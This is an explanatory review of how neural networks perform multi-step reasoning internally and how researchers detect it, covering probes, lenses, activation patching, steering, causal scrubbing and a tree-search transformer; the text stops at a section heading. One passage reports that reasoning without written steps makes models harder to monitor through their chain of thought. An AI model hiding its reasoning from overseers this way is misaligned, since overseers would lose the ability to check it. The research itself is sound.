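# Emergent multi-step reasoning in neural networks: how the internal mechanisms form and how they can improve training

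## What multi-step reasoning inside a network is

In multi-step reasoning inside a neural network, the network works out an intermediate result, holds it in its activations (the numbers that pass from one part of the network to the next) and uses it to reach an answer. A simple case is the unfinished sentence "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the running example in *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024). A language model, which is a network that predicts the next piece of a text, should continue it with "Yoko Ono". The model may recall a direct association between the song and Yoko Ono, or it may first identify John Lennon as the performer and then find his spouse. Both routes produce the same words, so a reader cannot tell from the output which one the model took.

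If an engineer edits a model's stored fact about whom John Lennon married, a model that goes through John Lennon will also change its answer to the longer question, while a model with a direct association will keep giving the old answer. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, say that weak internal reasoning causes this problem with updates and also leads to redundant storage. In one experiment, they generated 2,000 artificial entities and gave each one 20 relations to others, which makes 40,000 single facts. Each entity then has 20 × 20 two-step routes, so the set implies 800,000 two-step facts, and a network that memorizes answers has to store each of those separately.

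### Hops, bridges and shortcuts

Biran and colleagues write a fact as a triple of source entity, relation and target entity, for instance (Imagine, performer, John Lennon). A *hop* is one lookup in a chain of such facts. The spouse question needs two, and John Lennon is its *bridge entity*, the middle item that links the hops and that the question never names. Wang and colleagues call a single stated fact an *atomic fact* and a fact that follows from combining atomic facts an *inferred fact*, and they compare the two to the axioms and theorems of a formal system. Their rule for two hops is

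(h, r₁, b) and (b, r₂, t) ⟹ (h, r₁, r₂, t)

where h is the entity at the head of the chain (Imagine), b the bridge, t the entity at its tail (Yoko Ono), and r₁ and r₂ the relations "performer" and "spouse".

The number of hops is a property of the question, and the network may need fewer steps to answer it. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, gives the example of asking on what day of the month the 17th US president was born. Writers introduce presidents by number so often that "17th US president" is almost another name for Andrew Johnson, so the question is closer to one hop than to the two its wording implies.

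A *shortcut* is a statistical cue that gives the right answer without the intermediate steps. Biran and colleagues looked for shortcuts by deleting parts of their questions. For example, "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" becomes "The spouse of Imagine is" or "The spouse of the performer is". If a model still answers Yoko Ono, it didn't need the deleted part. They discarded every question that a model could answer with a part missing, which removed about 10,500 of 82,020 questions for LLaMA 3 8B, an open model from Meta. As they point out, even after this filtering a model could still treat "spouse of the performer of" as one relation and never compute the performer.

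*Implicit reasoning* means combining facts without writing the steps out, though its definition varies slightly between papers. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (Yao, Du and colleagues) defines it as solving multi-hop tasks in a single forward pass, meaning one run of the input through the network, without *chain of thought*, the reasoning steps that a language model writes as text before its answer. Read literally, this definition would include a model that had memorized every answer. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes the process, in which the model performs the inference within its activations. A study of mechanisms needs this stricter definition, which excludes a correct answer, such as "Yoko Ono", that the model only recalled.

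So a right answer is weak evidence of multi-step reasoning. The evidence is stronger if a researcher can read "John Lennon" from the activations with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained for that purpose. It is much stronger if the researcher replaces that part of the activations with its value from a question about another singer and the answer changes to match, a technique called activation patching. A probe can find the bridge entity even when patching it doesn't change the answer, because the network may compute the entity without using it.

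### How a transformer carries an intermediate result

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers; GPT-3, the OpenAI model of 2020, has 96. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the whole stack as a series of additions to one running vector at each token position, which they call the *residual stream*. In simplified form, each layer does this:

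x(layer) = x(layer − 1) + attention output + feed-forward output

After the last layer, the vector is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers added to it. A result that layer 10 adds is therefore still there for layer 40, unless a layer in between cancels it by adding its negative.

Each layer has several *attention heads*, which move information between token positions. At a given position, a head assigns a weight to that position and each earlier one, reads part of the residual stream at each, and adds the weighted sum to the stream at the current position. The weights depend on the content of the vectors, so a head can pick out, say, the most recent name. The feed-forward part, often called the MLP, processes one position at a time and adds new content based on what is already there. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*,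 give an example in which a position already carries "Michael Jordan" and "sport", and a feed-forward layer can combine them into something like "discussion about basketball". After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a score for every possible next token.

The two-hop route might use these parts as follows. At the position of "Imagine", a head brings in the information that the performer is needed, and a feed-forward layer adds a component that represents John Lennon, whose name never appears in the text. Some layers later, another head copies this component to the position of "is", where a feed-forward layer combines it with "spouse" and adds one for Yoko Ono.

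### Why the number of layers limits the number of steps

The second lookup in this sketch takes the result of the first as its input, so it has to happen later in the stack. Each token goes through the stack once, from bottom to top, so the number of layers limits how many steps can build on one another's results in a single pass. A transformer can, however, run a very large number of independent steps in parallel.

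Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) quantify this ceiling in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They divide a network into elementary operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and count the operations on the longest path where each depends on the one before. For Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, they get an upper bound of 11,662 at the maximum text length. Doubling the text length adds only 20, because long sums can be computed by adding pairs of numbers in parallel. A single hop takes many of these operations, so the bound does not convert into a number of hops.

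Yao and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on chains of two, three and four hops. They found that the number of layers required grows linearly with the number of hops, while the training data required grows exponentially, so data may well become the limit before depth does. Storage is another constraint. Wang and colleagues point out that the layers of a standard transformer do not share memory. If the lower layers store the fact that John Lennon married Yoko Ono, the upper layers cannot retrieve it from there, so a network that needs the fact for a second hop has to store another copy higher up.

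Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, informally tested where a strong recent model starts to fail. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, had to answer at once without written reasoning. One question asked it to identify the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in the surname, and give the chemical element with that atomic number. Astra answered correctly in all 20 attempts. When the question described Belgrade as the farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube, accuracy fell to 70%. It fell to 62% when the question also described the Danube as the longest river through Ulm, and to 20% when it also described Ulm as the birth city of Albert Einstein. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30% on the easiest version and almost nothing on the others. The decline is consistent with a limit on depth, though each added hop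 also adds a fact that the model might fail to recall.

There are two ways around the ceiling. One is to write. When a model produces a token, that token goes back in at the bottom of the stack, so a result from the last layer becomes available to the first. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that a standard transformer has no other way to send information from later layers to earlier ones, which is why long chains of dependent steps have to pass through the chain of thought. (The formal theory of what written steps add belongs with the evidence on chain of thought.)

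The other way is recurrence, in which a *recurrent-depth* or *looped* transformer applies the same layers several times before it produces a token. This adds depth without adding parameters. It also eases the storage problem, because the model can use facts stored in early layers again on the next round. *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) described claims that Astra works this way as rumors. According to *OpenAI新Transformer火了，Astra架构首次曝光* (新智元, 2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki replied that the computation graph of the company's most advanced models is at most about twice as deep as GPT-4's. Subramani suspects that looping could help a great deal even within that factor of two, because each round gives the model another chance to retrieve facts and passes on a whole vector, while writing passes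 on only one token. This is a guess, since OpenAI has not disclosed the model's design.

### What "emergent" means

This kind of reasoning is *emergent* when the training objective rewards the answer but not the intermediate step. For example, Wang and colleagues trained networks on atomic facts and inferred facts, and in both cases the network had to predict only the final entity. In the running example, such a network learns separately that John Lennon performed Imagine. But on the two-hop question it gets no credit for passing through John Lennon, and memorizing the answer would work just as well on the training examples. If the two-hop mechanism forms anyway, something other than an explicit target must have favored it. Reasoning that a model learns by imitating worked solutions, with the middle step written out, is not emergent in this sense.

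"Emergent" also has a better-known meaning, which describes abilities that are missing in small models and appear suddenly in large ones. That meaning concerns scale and is independent of the one above. Wang and colleagues saw two-hop reasoning form in a transformer of only eight layers, and larger models behaved much the same but took fewer training steps. The network fitted its training examples early but became good at unseen combinations only much later, a pattern called grokking. So an emergent mechanism may form late in training, and perhaps abruptly, without any change in the size of the model.

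### Planning

In games, the intermediate results are future moves, and the corresponding ability is planning. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) defines planning for a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a careless push can make the level unsolvable. Older definitions assume an explicit model of the world, like the one DeepMind's MuZero searches through before each move, but the Sokoban network has no such model. The paper therefore defines a plan as a sequence of possible future actions, and requires that the network form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence its actions.

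Planning differs from a chain of lookups in that it requires evaluation. To answer the spouse question, the network only has to follow one path, whereas a planner has to be able to drop a path that leads nowhere. A large collection of learned rules of thumb might explain both the Sokoban network's skilled play and its improvement with extra computing time, so neither is enough to show that it plans. The network is also recurrent. It runs its three layers three times before every move and carries its internal state over to the next move, so the depth limit of a single pass through a transformer does not apply to it in the same form.

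### Why researchers study it

Much of this research aims to explain how such computation forms: which components carry it out, when they appear in training, and why a network sometimes learns a shortcut instead. Pan and colleagues write that the field still lacks a unified theory of this. Researchers also aim to use these explanations to improve training. Wang and colleagues found that the ratio of inferred to atomic facts in the training data governs how fast the two-hop mechanism forms, which can guide the choice of data. They also traced a failure on new combinations to the layers not sharing memory, which is a reason to change the architecture.

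Success at the second aim makes a model's reasoning harder to check. Reasoning without written steps is faster and takes less compute, but nobody can read it. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models get better at reasoning without written steps as their basic text prediction improves, and also through some changes in architecture. It concludes that more intelligent systems will be harder to monitor through their chain of thought. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers may want to avoid recurrent architectures for this reason, although Wang and colleagues propose recurrence as one of their remedies.

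## How internal reasoning steps are detected

When a network doesn't write down a reasoning step, the step appears only in its activations, which are unlabeled. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes two ways to interpret them. Researchers can take the network apart and work out what each part does, or start from a concept, such as John Lennon, and look for the part that corresponds to it. The second approach suits multi-step questions because the question's writer knows what the middle step should be. Among the methods that start from a concept, linear probes give the weakest evidence, and causal scrubbing, which tests a full account of how the network reaches its answer, gives the strongest.

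### Linear probes

To look for a bridge entity with a linear probe, a researcher runs a few thousand two-hop questions through the network, saves the residual stream at one layer and one token position, and labels each saved vector, here with the name of the performer. The probe, usually a logistic regression, learns a direction for each label and scores a new vector by how far it extends in that direction. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy or its F1 score, which penalizes both false alarms and misses and has a maximum of 1. A high score on new questions means that the vectors contain information about the performer that a very simple calculation can extract.

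But the probe is itself a trained model, so it may learn the task instead of reading off the network's solution. The vector at "Imagine" also contains the song title, so a probe with enough examples could memorize who performed what. Researchers therefore compare the score with a baseline, such as the same probe on the raw input. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison for a small transformer that finds paths through trees. A probe for the tree's links had an F1 score of 0.11 on the raw token vectors and 1.00 after the first layer. The probe was equally powerful both times, so the improvement must have come from the first layer.

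Comparing a probe with a baseline can't show that the network uses the information the probe finds. Sharkey and colleagues point out that probes detect correlations in the activations rather than causal variables.

### An early attempt: MechanisticProbe

In *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2023) tried to recover a whole reasoning process with a probe called MechanisticProbe. They represented the correct solution to a problem as a tree, with the useful information at the leaves and the conclusion at the root. In one task, GPT-2 had to find the k-th smallest of 16 numbers. The leaves of the tree for this task are the k smallest numbers, and the root is the answer.

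The probe's input was not the residual stream but the attention that the last token pays to each earlier item, averaged over the heads in a layer. From this, one classifier predicted which items belong in the tree and another predicted their height. Both were nearest-neighbor classifiers, which label an example by looking up the most similar known ones and so have little capacity to learn the task themselves. The baseline was an untrained network with random weights:

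score = (F1 of the model − F1 of the random network) / (1 − F1 of the random network)

After fine-tuning on the task, GPT-2 scored between 77% and 94% for selecting the numbers, depending on k, and between 88% and 98% for their heights. Before fine-tuning, when it could not do the task at all, it scored at most 26% for selection and 21% for heights. The selection was readable from the early layers, but the final choice was readable only from about layer 10 of 12, which fits a two-stage process.

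The results for LLaMA 7B on ProofWriter, a set of short logic problems, are harder to interpret. The score for selecting the useful statements fell from 45% with four statements to 9% with 24, yet the model still answered 86% of the longer problems correctly. Either the model kept track of the useful statements in a way that averaged attention doesn't reveal, or it reached many of its answers in some other way.

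Hou and colleagues also removed heads from the fine-tuned GPT-2, because attention might encode the tree by accident. Removing the 10% of heads that focused most on numbers of a particular rank reduced accuracy sharply, while removing 40% of those that focused on particular positions barely affected it. So the network needs heads that are sensitive to size, but any method of finding the k-th smallest number would need them, whether or not it works in two stages.

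### The logit lens

The logit lens involves no training, so it avoids the problem of a probe that learns the task. The researcher again takes the residual stream at some layer and position, but passes it straight to the model's own output layer, skipping the remaining layers, to get a ranked list of next tokens. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method in *interpreting GPT* (2020) with a 48-layer version of GPT-2. The early layers often gave nonsense or a word of the right type, and the guesses then gradually approached the final prediction. In the running example, if "John" or "Lennon" ranked highly in the middle layers and "Yoko" ranked highest later, this would suggest that the network finds the performer as a step toward finding the spouse.

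The logit lens works to the extent that all layers represent things in the same coordinates. This is plausible, since they all add to one residual stream, but nothing enforces it. Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the logit lens gave no plausible predictions for models such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Their tuned lens applies a learned correction to each layer's output before decoding it. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), a correction of this kind raised decoding accuracy in the middle layers from 0.05–0.08 to 0.30–0.36.

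For finding intermediate steps, however, the tuned lens has a drawback. Its training objective is to match the model's final output, so it tends to skip ahead to the answer, according to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic. The paper proposes a *Jacobian lens* instead. For each layer, the researchers measured how a small change in the residual stream changes the final layer's vector, at the same position and at later ones, and averaged this over a thousand texts. The result is a matrix J that translates the layer's vector h into the coordinates of the output layer W:

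lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

Here norm rescales the vector and softmax turns scores into probabilities. If J is the identity matrix, the formula is the ordinary logit lens. When Claude Opus 4.5 had to compute (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21 reached the top of the lens's list first, then 42, and 49 only in the final layers.

Precision should not be expected in general. The Jacobian lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* describes it as useful mainly for generating hypotheses and likely to produce many false positives, and *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* reports a failed attempt to reproduce it on GPT-2, an older model. All lenses also share a limit that *PatchLens* (2026) points out: later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and information the model relies on may never appear among the top tokens.

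### Activation patching

Activation patching tests whether the network uses a step. It takes two inputs with different answers, say the question about Imagine, with the answer r = Yoko Ono, and the same question about Jolene, with the answer r′ = Carl Dean, Dolly Parton's husband. The researcher runs the first question and saves an activation, then runs the second with the saved activation in place of its own. The measure is the *logit difference*, where a logit is the model's score for a token before it becomes a probability:

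LD = logit(r) − logit(r′)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that LD is −4 on the unmodified Jolene question, because the model prefers Carl Dean, and +3 after the patch. The patched activation has then moved the answer to Yoko Ono, so it carries something that the answer depends on. Repeating this for each layer and position gives a map of where that information is. (Back-patching, a variant, moves an activation to an earlier layer.)

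The map does not show what the information is. At the position of the song title, the patched vector contains "Imagine" as well as anything the network has computed about it. Patching this vector would change the answer even if the network retrieved Yoko Ono directly from the song, without computing John Lennon first.

A patch can also push the network into a state that never occurs in normal use, and its behavior in that state may reveal little about how it normally works. This risk is greatest when researchers set an activation to zero, replace it with its average or add random noise. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) argues for using real activations from other inputs, which keep their usual range and variation and lose only their connection to the current question. Even so, part of the network's state comes from one question and part from another, a combination that may never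 arise naturally. If a patch has no effect, another component may hold a copy of the same information.

### Steering along a direction

Steering changes one concept in an activation and leaves the rest alone. The researcher takes a direction v, for example from a probe or a lens, and adds a multiple of it to the residual stream, so that h becomes h + αv. The network then continues from the changed activation, and the researcher checks whether its answer changes as it should if v represents the concept. A related method swaps two concepts by measuring how strongly h points in each of their directions and exchanging the two amounts. Steering also provides some of the evidence that the Sokoban network plans.

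The Anthropic paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* applies the swap to the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Exchanging the spider direction for the ant direction changed Claude's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-hop questions, the swap produced the intended new answer in 54% of cases for Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

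The spider direction might already partly encode the answer "8", in which case the swap would change the answer directly. To test this, the researchers also swapped the answers themselves. Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the stack of layers, as expected if the network first identifies the animal and then looks up how many legs it has.

The same paper has good evidence that a model may not use information that a probe can read. The researchers made probes for the middle step of 90 questions and split each probe direction into a small part that the lens directions could reproduce, typically 10–15% of its variance, and the remainder. Swapping the small part changed the answer as intended in 61% of cases, while swapping the remainder did so in 28%. The latter figure fell to 6% when they prevented the remainder from influencing the small part. So most of what the probes picked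 up had little effect on the answer.

In another test, Claude read a Spanish passage, and the researchers swapped its internal representation of "Spanish" for "French". When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When they asked for a continuation, Claude still wrote fluent Spanish. The lens showed "Spanish" in both cases, but only the answer about the author depended on that representation.

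Steering can also mislead, because a direction added with a large enough α may force an answer that the network would normally reach another way. It is best to try several strengths and to check that unrelated directions of the same size don't have a similar effect.

### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing tests a whole explanation at once. The researcher states a hypothesis as two diagrams, one of the network's actual computation and a simpler one of what they believe it computes, and specifies which parts correspond. The procedure then replaces activations with those from other inputs wherever the hypothesis implies that the replacement should not matter.

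Suppose a researcher hypothesizes that a certain attention head passes on only the performer. The researcher can test this by replacing the head's output on the Imagine question with its output on "The birthplace of the performer of Jealous Guy is". John Lennon performed both songs, so if the hypothesis is right, the answer should still be Yoko Ono. If the head instead passes on a finished answer, the network will receive "Liverpool" and do worse. The test doesn't rule out every other explanation, because a network that had memorized the spouse for each song title would also pass. Activations that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant can be replaced with activations from any question.

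The output is the share of the network's performance that survives. Brinkmann and colleagues compute it from three losses, where the loss is a penalty for wrong or unsure predictions:

score = (L_scrubbed − L_random) / (L_model − L_random)

For example, if the loss is 0.10 for the intact model, 0.20 after scrubbing, and 2.77 for random guessing among 16 options, the score is (0.20 − 2.77) / (0.10 − 2.77), or about 0.96. A score of 1 would mean that the replacements did not change the loss, and a score of 0 would mean that the scrubbed network does no better than guessing. Scrubbing doubles the loss in this example, lowering the typical probability of the right answer from about 90% to 82%, but the score is still high because the loss from guessing is so much larger. The score also depends on the choice of baseline, so scores from different papers are not directly comparable.

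Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that judges whether a sequence of parentheses is balanced. The hypothesis was that two heads check that the numbers of opening and closing parentheses match and that the sequence starts correctly, while a third checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. The hypothesis scored 88% with a detailed account of how the first two heads work, 84% with a detailed account of the third head instead, and 72% with both. More specific hypotheses permit more replacements, which gives them more chances to fail. In a second test, a simple and popular explanation of how a model continues repeated text scored only 35%, and the researchers had to add several more pathways to reach 86%.

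It is unclear how good 72% is. One of the method's developers later commented, "I don't really know what those numbers mean", and proposed judging explanations by whether they help with some practical task.

A hypothesis with a high scrubbing score can still be incomplete or wrong. It may fit only part of the data. In the tree-search transformer, scrubbing preserved almost all of the performance on short paths but not on long ones. A hypothesis may also leave out a component that suppresses a rule of thumb where the rule fails. Leaving it out doesn't lower the score on examples where the rule works, so the explanation looks complete on those examples. And if two features always occur together in the data, scrubbing can't show which of them the network represents.

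### Attribution graphs

These methods all require a guess about what the step is, but researchers can use attribution graphs to look for steps without one. Single neurons are a poor starting point because one neuron often responds to several kinds of things, as Sharkey and colleagues note. Researchers instead train a *replacement model*, which imitates the original model's feed-forward layers using many learned features, only a few of which are active at a time. One feature might respond to any reference to John Lennon, however it is worded.

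For a single prompt, researchers calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later feature and to the scores of the possible next tokens, then keep the strongest connections as a graph. In the running example, the graph might show "Imagine" activating a John Lennon feature, which combines with a "spouse" feature to raise the score of "Yoko". The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) covers circuit discovery with replacement models as a separate topic.

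The graph describes the replacement model, which only approximates the original:

original layer's output = sum of the features' outputs + error

Researchers add the replacement model's error to the graph as extra nodes so that the graph ends in the original network's answer. Nobody can interpret these nodes, and an important step may be hidden in them. The replacement can also reach the same output by a different route. Researchers usually keep the original's attention weights fixed, so the graph shows what the attention heads moved but not why they attended where they did. The graph is therefore a hypothesis about the original network, and researchers can test it by suppressing the John Lennon feature in that network and checking whether the answer changes.

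### Repeating the measurements during training

To learn when a mechanism forms, researchers save copies of the network, known as *checkpoints*, at intervals during training and make the same measurement on each. They can compare the results with the network's accuracy on training examples and on unseen ones. Pan and colleagues describe a study by Ye and colleagues (2025) that combined patching between different questions with a measure of how similar the network's vectors are. The network became good at unseen combinations when its middle-layer vectors for the same bridge entity began to cluster.

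It is safer to train a new probe for each checkpoint. A probe from the last checkpoint may fail on an early one only because the relevant direction has since moved. The new probes show when the information becomes readable, and patching shows when the answer starts to depend on it. In an invented example, probes find the performer from training step 10,000 onward, but patching has no effect until step 60,000. The network would then have learned the first hop long before it used the result for a second. To test whether the mechanism causes the improvement in accuracy, researchers can suppress it from an early checkpoint onward as training continues and see whether the ability still develops.

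## Following a chain of links one layer at a time

Brinkmann and colleagues analyzed a transformer small enough for them to explain most of what it does. Its task is to find paths in trees. A tree is a set of nodes joined by one-way links called edges, and every node except the root has exactly one parent. Nodes without children are leaves. Each tree has 16 numbered nodes, and each node has at most two children. The prompt lists the 15 edges in random order, followed by the goal, which is a leaf, and then the root. The model has to write the path from the root to the goal, one node at a time.

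If the root has two children, the model has to work out which one leads to the goal before it writes anything, and the edges it needs may be anywhere in the list. Training rewards only the right next node and doesn't specify how to find it.

The model has six layers, one attention head per layer and 1.2 million parameters. After training on 150,000 trees, it wrote the complete path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 unseen trees. Memorization can't explain this, because the paper's formula gives about 2 × 10²⁰ different trees with 16 labeled nodes.

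### Climbing from the goal

A node can have two children but only one parent, so a search from the goal up to the root has only one possible path. The model searches in this direction. In a smaller tree with the edges 5→7, 1→3, 2→5, 7→8, 1→2, 5→6 and 2→4, where the root is 1 and the goal is 8, the correct path is 1, 2, 5, 7, 8.

Layer 1 prepares the search by copying each edge's first node to the position of its second, so the "8" in 7→8 now carries both 7 and 8. It also copies the goal to the last position in the prompt, which holds the current node, 1.

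The later layers contain what the paper calls *deduction heads*. A deduction head takes the node that the previous layer added at the last position, finds the edge that ends in that node, and copies the edge's starting node to the last position. Each layer therefore climbs one edge:

| Layer | Edge found | Chain at the last position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 8 |
| 2 | 7→8 | 8, 7 |
| 3 | 5→7 | 8, 7, 5 |
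| 4 | 2→5 | 8, 7, 5, 2 |
| 5 | 1→2 | 8, 7, 5, 2, 1 |

The chain has now reached the current node, and the node just before it in the chain, 2, is the next step on the path. No edges are left to climb, so the head in layer 6 does not act as a deduction head. Once the model has written 2, it runs again with 2 as the current node. Layer 1 only does preparation, so a model with L layers can climb at most L − 1 edges this way, which is five here.

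Linear probes support the account of layer 1. Their F1 score for recovering the goal from the path positions rose from 0.03 before the layer to 1.00 after it. They could recover the full edge from the position of its second node but hardly at all from that of its first (0.19), as expected in a model where each token receives information only from itself and earlier tokens.

The researchers tested the climb itself with causal scrubbing. If the head in layer 4 passes on only the node three edges above the goal, its output should be interchangeable between any two trees with the same node in that position. When they swapped such outputs for each head, the model kept close to 100% of its performance on paths of up to five edges.

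### Paths longer than five edges

For longer paths, the model also climbs from other nodes in parallel, using positions whose own content it doesn't need, such as commas or nodes that layer 1 has already copied elsewhere. The paper calls these *register tokens* because they serve as working memory. Each one starts climbing before the goal appears in the prompt, so its starting node can't depend on the goal and instead depends mostly on the token's position. The token at position 36, for example, usually starts from node 6, unless node 6 is a leaf or has not yet appeared as the start of an edge.

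Suppose the small tree continues upward, with 10→1, 11→10 and 12→11, and the current node is 12, seven edges from the goal. After layer 4, the last position holds 8, 7, 5, 2, and a register token that started from 2 would hold 2, 1, 10, 11. The two chains share node 2, so a head can copy the second chain to the last position and extend the climb by three edges at once. The combined chain reaches 11, which is the right next step.

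A probe could read these partial paths from the register tokens after layer 4 with an F1 score of 0.93. To test whether the model uses the paths, the researchers replaced the register tokens' activations with those from another tree. This had no effect when the goal was up to four edges away, very little effect at five, and a large effect beyond that.

Even then, the prediction did not depend only on the register tokens. The model also favors children of the current node that are not leaves. A leaf that isn't the goal is a dead end, so if one of two children is a leaf, the other is the better guess. The heads in layers 5 and 6 implement this heuristic by attending to every edge except those that leave the current node. Each edge they attend to raises the score of its first node and lowers the score of its second. Every node already on the path also loses some score.

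In the eight-node tree, suppose 1 is the current node and each effect counts as one point (the real weights vary). Node 2 gets two points because two edges start from it. Node 3, a leaf, gets none. Node 5 gets two points and loses one, and nodes 4, 6 and 8 each lose one, so node 2 has the highest score without any search. The rule can't help if both children of the current node have children of their own. But a long path uses most of the 16 nodes and leaves few for side branches, so the rule works well on the long paths where climbing falls short.

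The explanation is weaker for these long paths. Scrubbing still supports the climbing account for the first four layers, but the model became confidently wrong when the researchers swapped the outputs of the last two heads as if they were deduction heads. The probe results are consistent with a change of role in the last two layers. Information about which nodes are the current node's children was absent after layer 4, partly readable after layer 5 (0.48) and almost fully readable after layer 6 (0.98). How the last two heads combine merging with the leaf rule is less certain than how the model climbs. The analysis also covers only prompts that list edges from the leaves upward, although the training lists were shuffled. Preliminary observations of other orders suggest similar mechanisms with different register tokens.

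### Keeping intermediate results apart

After layer 4 in the example, the last position holds the current node and a chain of four others, all added into one vector. The next head must use only the latest node. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Buffer Mechanism for Multi-Step Information Reasoning in Language Models*, explain how a head could do this. They trained small transformers on a simpler task. The prompt lists links such as A→B and B→C and ends with a starting token, and the model has to give the token a fixed number of steps further on. The model doesn't need to search, so it follows the links forward from the starting token.

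Each layer's attention multiplies whatever it copies by a matrix of its own. A position that has received n items a₁ to aₙ from different layers therefore holds

x = a₁W₁ + a₂W₂ + … + aₙWₙ

If the matrices are random and large, they barely overlap, and each acts as a separate *buffer*. Multiplying x by the transpose of W₂ recovers a₂ plus some noise from the other items. A later layer can learn to extract the newest result at the last position and the first token of each link elsewhere, then attend where the two match. By the paper's estimate, the error in this comparison is of order n/√d, where d is the length of the vector, so longer vectors can hold more results.

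This comparison works for any token, including one the model has never trained on. A three-layer model that learned two-step questions answered 100% of new sequences correctly, and over 82% of sequences whose middle token had never appeared in training. Its accuracy rose during training along with a measure of how well its weights matched tokens in this way. That is only a correlation, but the researchers also set the weights of an eight-layer model by hand, using untrained random matrices as buffers, and this model could take seven steps. This shows that buffers are sufficient for following a chain, though the hand-set model used vectors of 10,000 numbers, compared with 400 in the trained model.

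Based on this account, the researchers also changed the training setup by adding fixed random matrices to the attention weights, each with a learned strength, which gives the model an extra buffer from the start. With 30,000 examples, a three-layer model that had failed to learn the two-step task learned it in most of the settings they tried. GPT-2 small needed 75% fewer training iterations to generalize on three-step logic questions. An earlier method adds the identity matrix instead, which helps with single steps but mixes the copied item with what is already there. It made no difference on the two-step task, as the buffer account predicts.

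### More steps than layers

A four-layer model should complete three steps if each layer after the first carries out one. Wang, Wang and colleagues trained a four-layer model that completed four, because its second layer carried out two steps in parallel at different positions. In general, every position can hold a stretch of the chain, and a layer can join stretches that share an end, so their length can double with each layer, from two links to four to eight.

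*Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (2025) puts the maximum number of steps for L layers on the order of 2^(L−1) to 3^(L−1), depending on how the prompt arranges the links. For six layers, that is roughly 32 to 243 steps, compared with five when the model follows one link at a time. In practice, the length of the vectors lowers the limit because each position has to store everything it has joined.

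Brinkmann's model climbs first and merges late, but Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, found models that merge throughout. They gave the models directed graphs without cycles, in which a node can have several parents, and asked for the next node on a path to the goal. To find the algorithm without guessing it in advance, they changed individual attention weights, identified those that affected the answer, and then altered the input to see what information each one relied on. In almost all of the 2,000 inputs they analyzed, each node's position stored a set of nodes reachable from it, or from which it could be reached, and successive layers joined these sets. They did not find the algorithm when they applied the same analysis to an untrained model.

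The model learned to search reliably only with suitable training data. In randomly generated graphs the goal is usually one or two steps away, and a model trained on those did poorly even at five steps. The researchers then generated graphs in which all search distances were equally common and simple cues didn't help. A six-layer model trained on these was nearly perfect on every kind of graph they tested. When they limited training to 12 steps, the model could also handle 13 and 14, but nothing longer. It often merged smaller sets than it could have, and training didn't push it to merge larger ones because it had more layers than its graphs required.

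### Whether larger graphs defeat learned search

With the model size fixed at eight layers, Saparov and colleagues found that the share of training runs that learned the task fell almost to zero as the graphs grew. Making the model wider didn't help. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, larger models reached a first plateau sooner, but the amount of training needed to get past it showed no clear relation to size. Training models to write out their search step by step made the task easier to learn and required only three or four layers, but larger graphs were still difficult. Bigger models then needed fewer examples but more total computation.

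They conclude that future transformers will not solve the search task with standard training. This goes further than their evidence, which comes from small models trained from scratch on graph problems alone. They acknowledge that much larger models, gradual training from easy to hard examples, or looped architectures might change the result. The experiments do show that a model can have enough layers to run an algorithm and still fail to learn it.

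A graph's difficulty also depends on its structure, not only its size. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) reports near-perfect accuracy at judging whether two nodes of a grid are connected, but poor generalization on graphs made of separate chains. The paper suggests this is because a model can assign the nodes of a grid coordinates in a few dimensions and infer from these whether a path exists. If so, a model could succeed on grids without following links.

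### What mathematicians have proved about training

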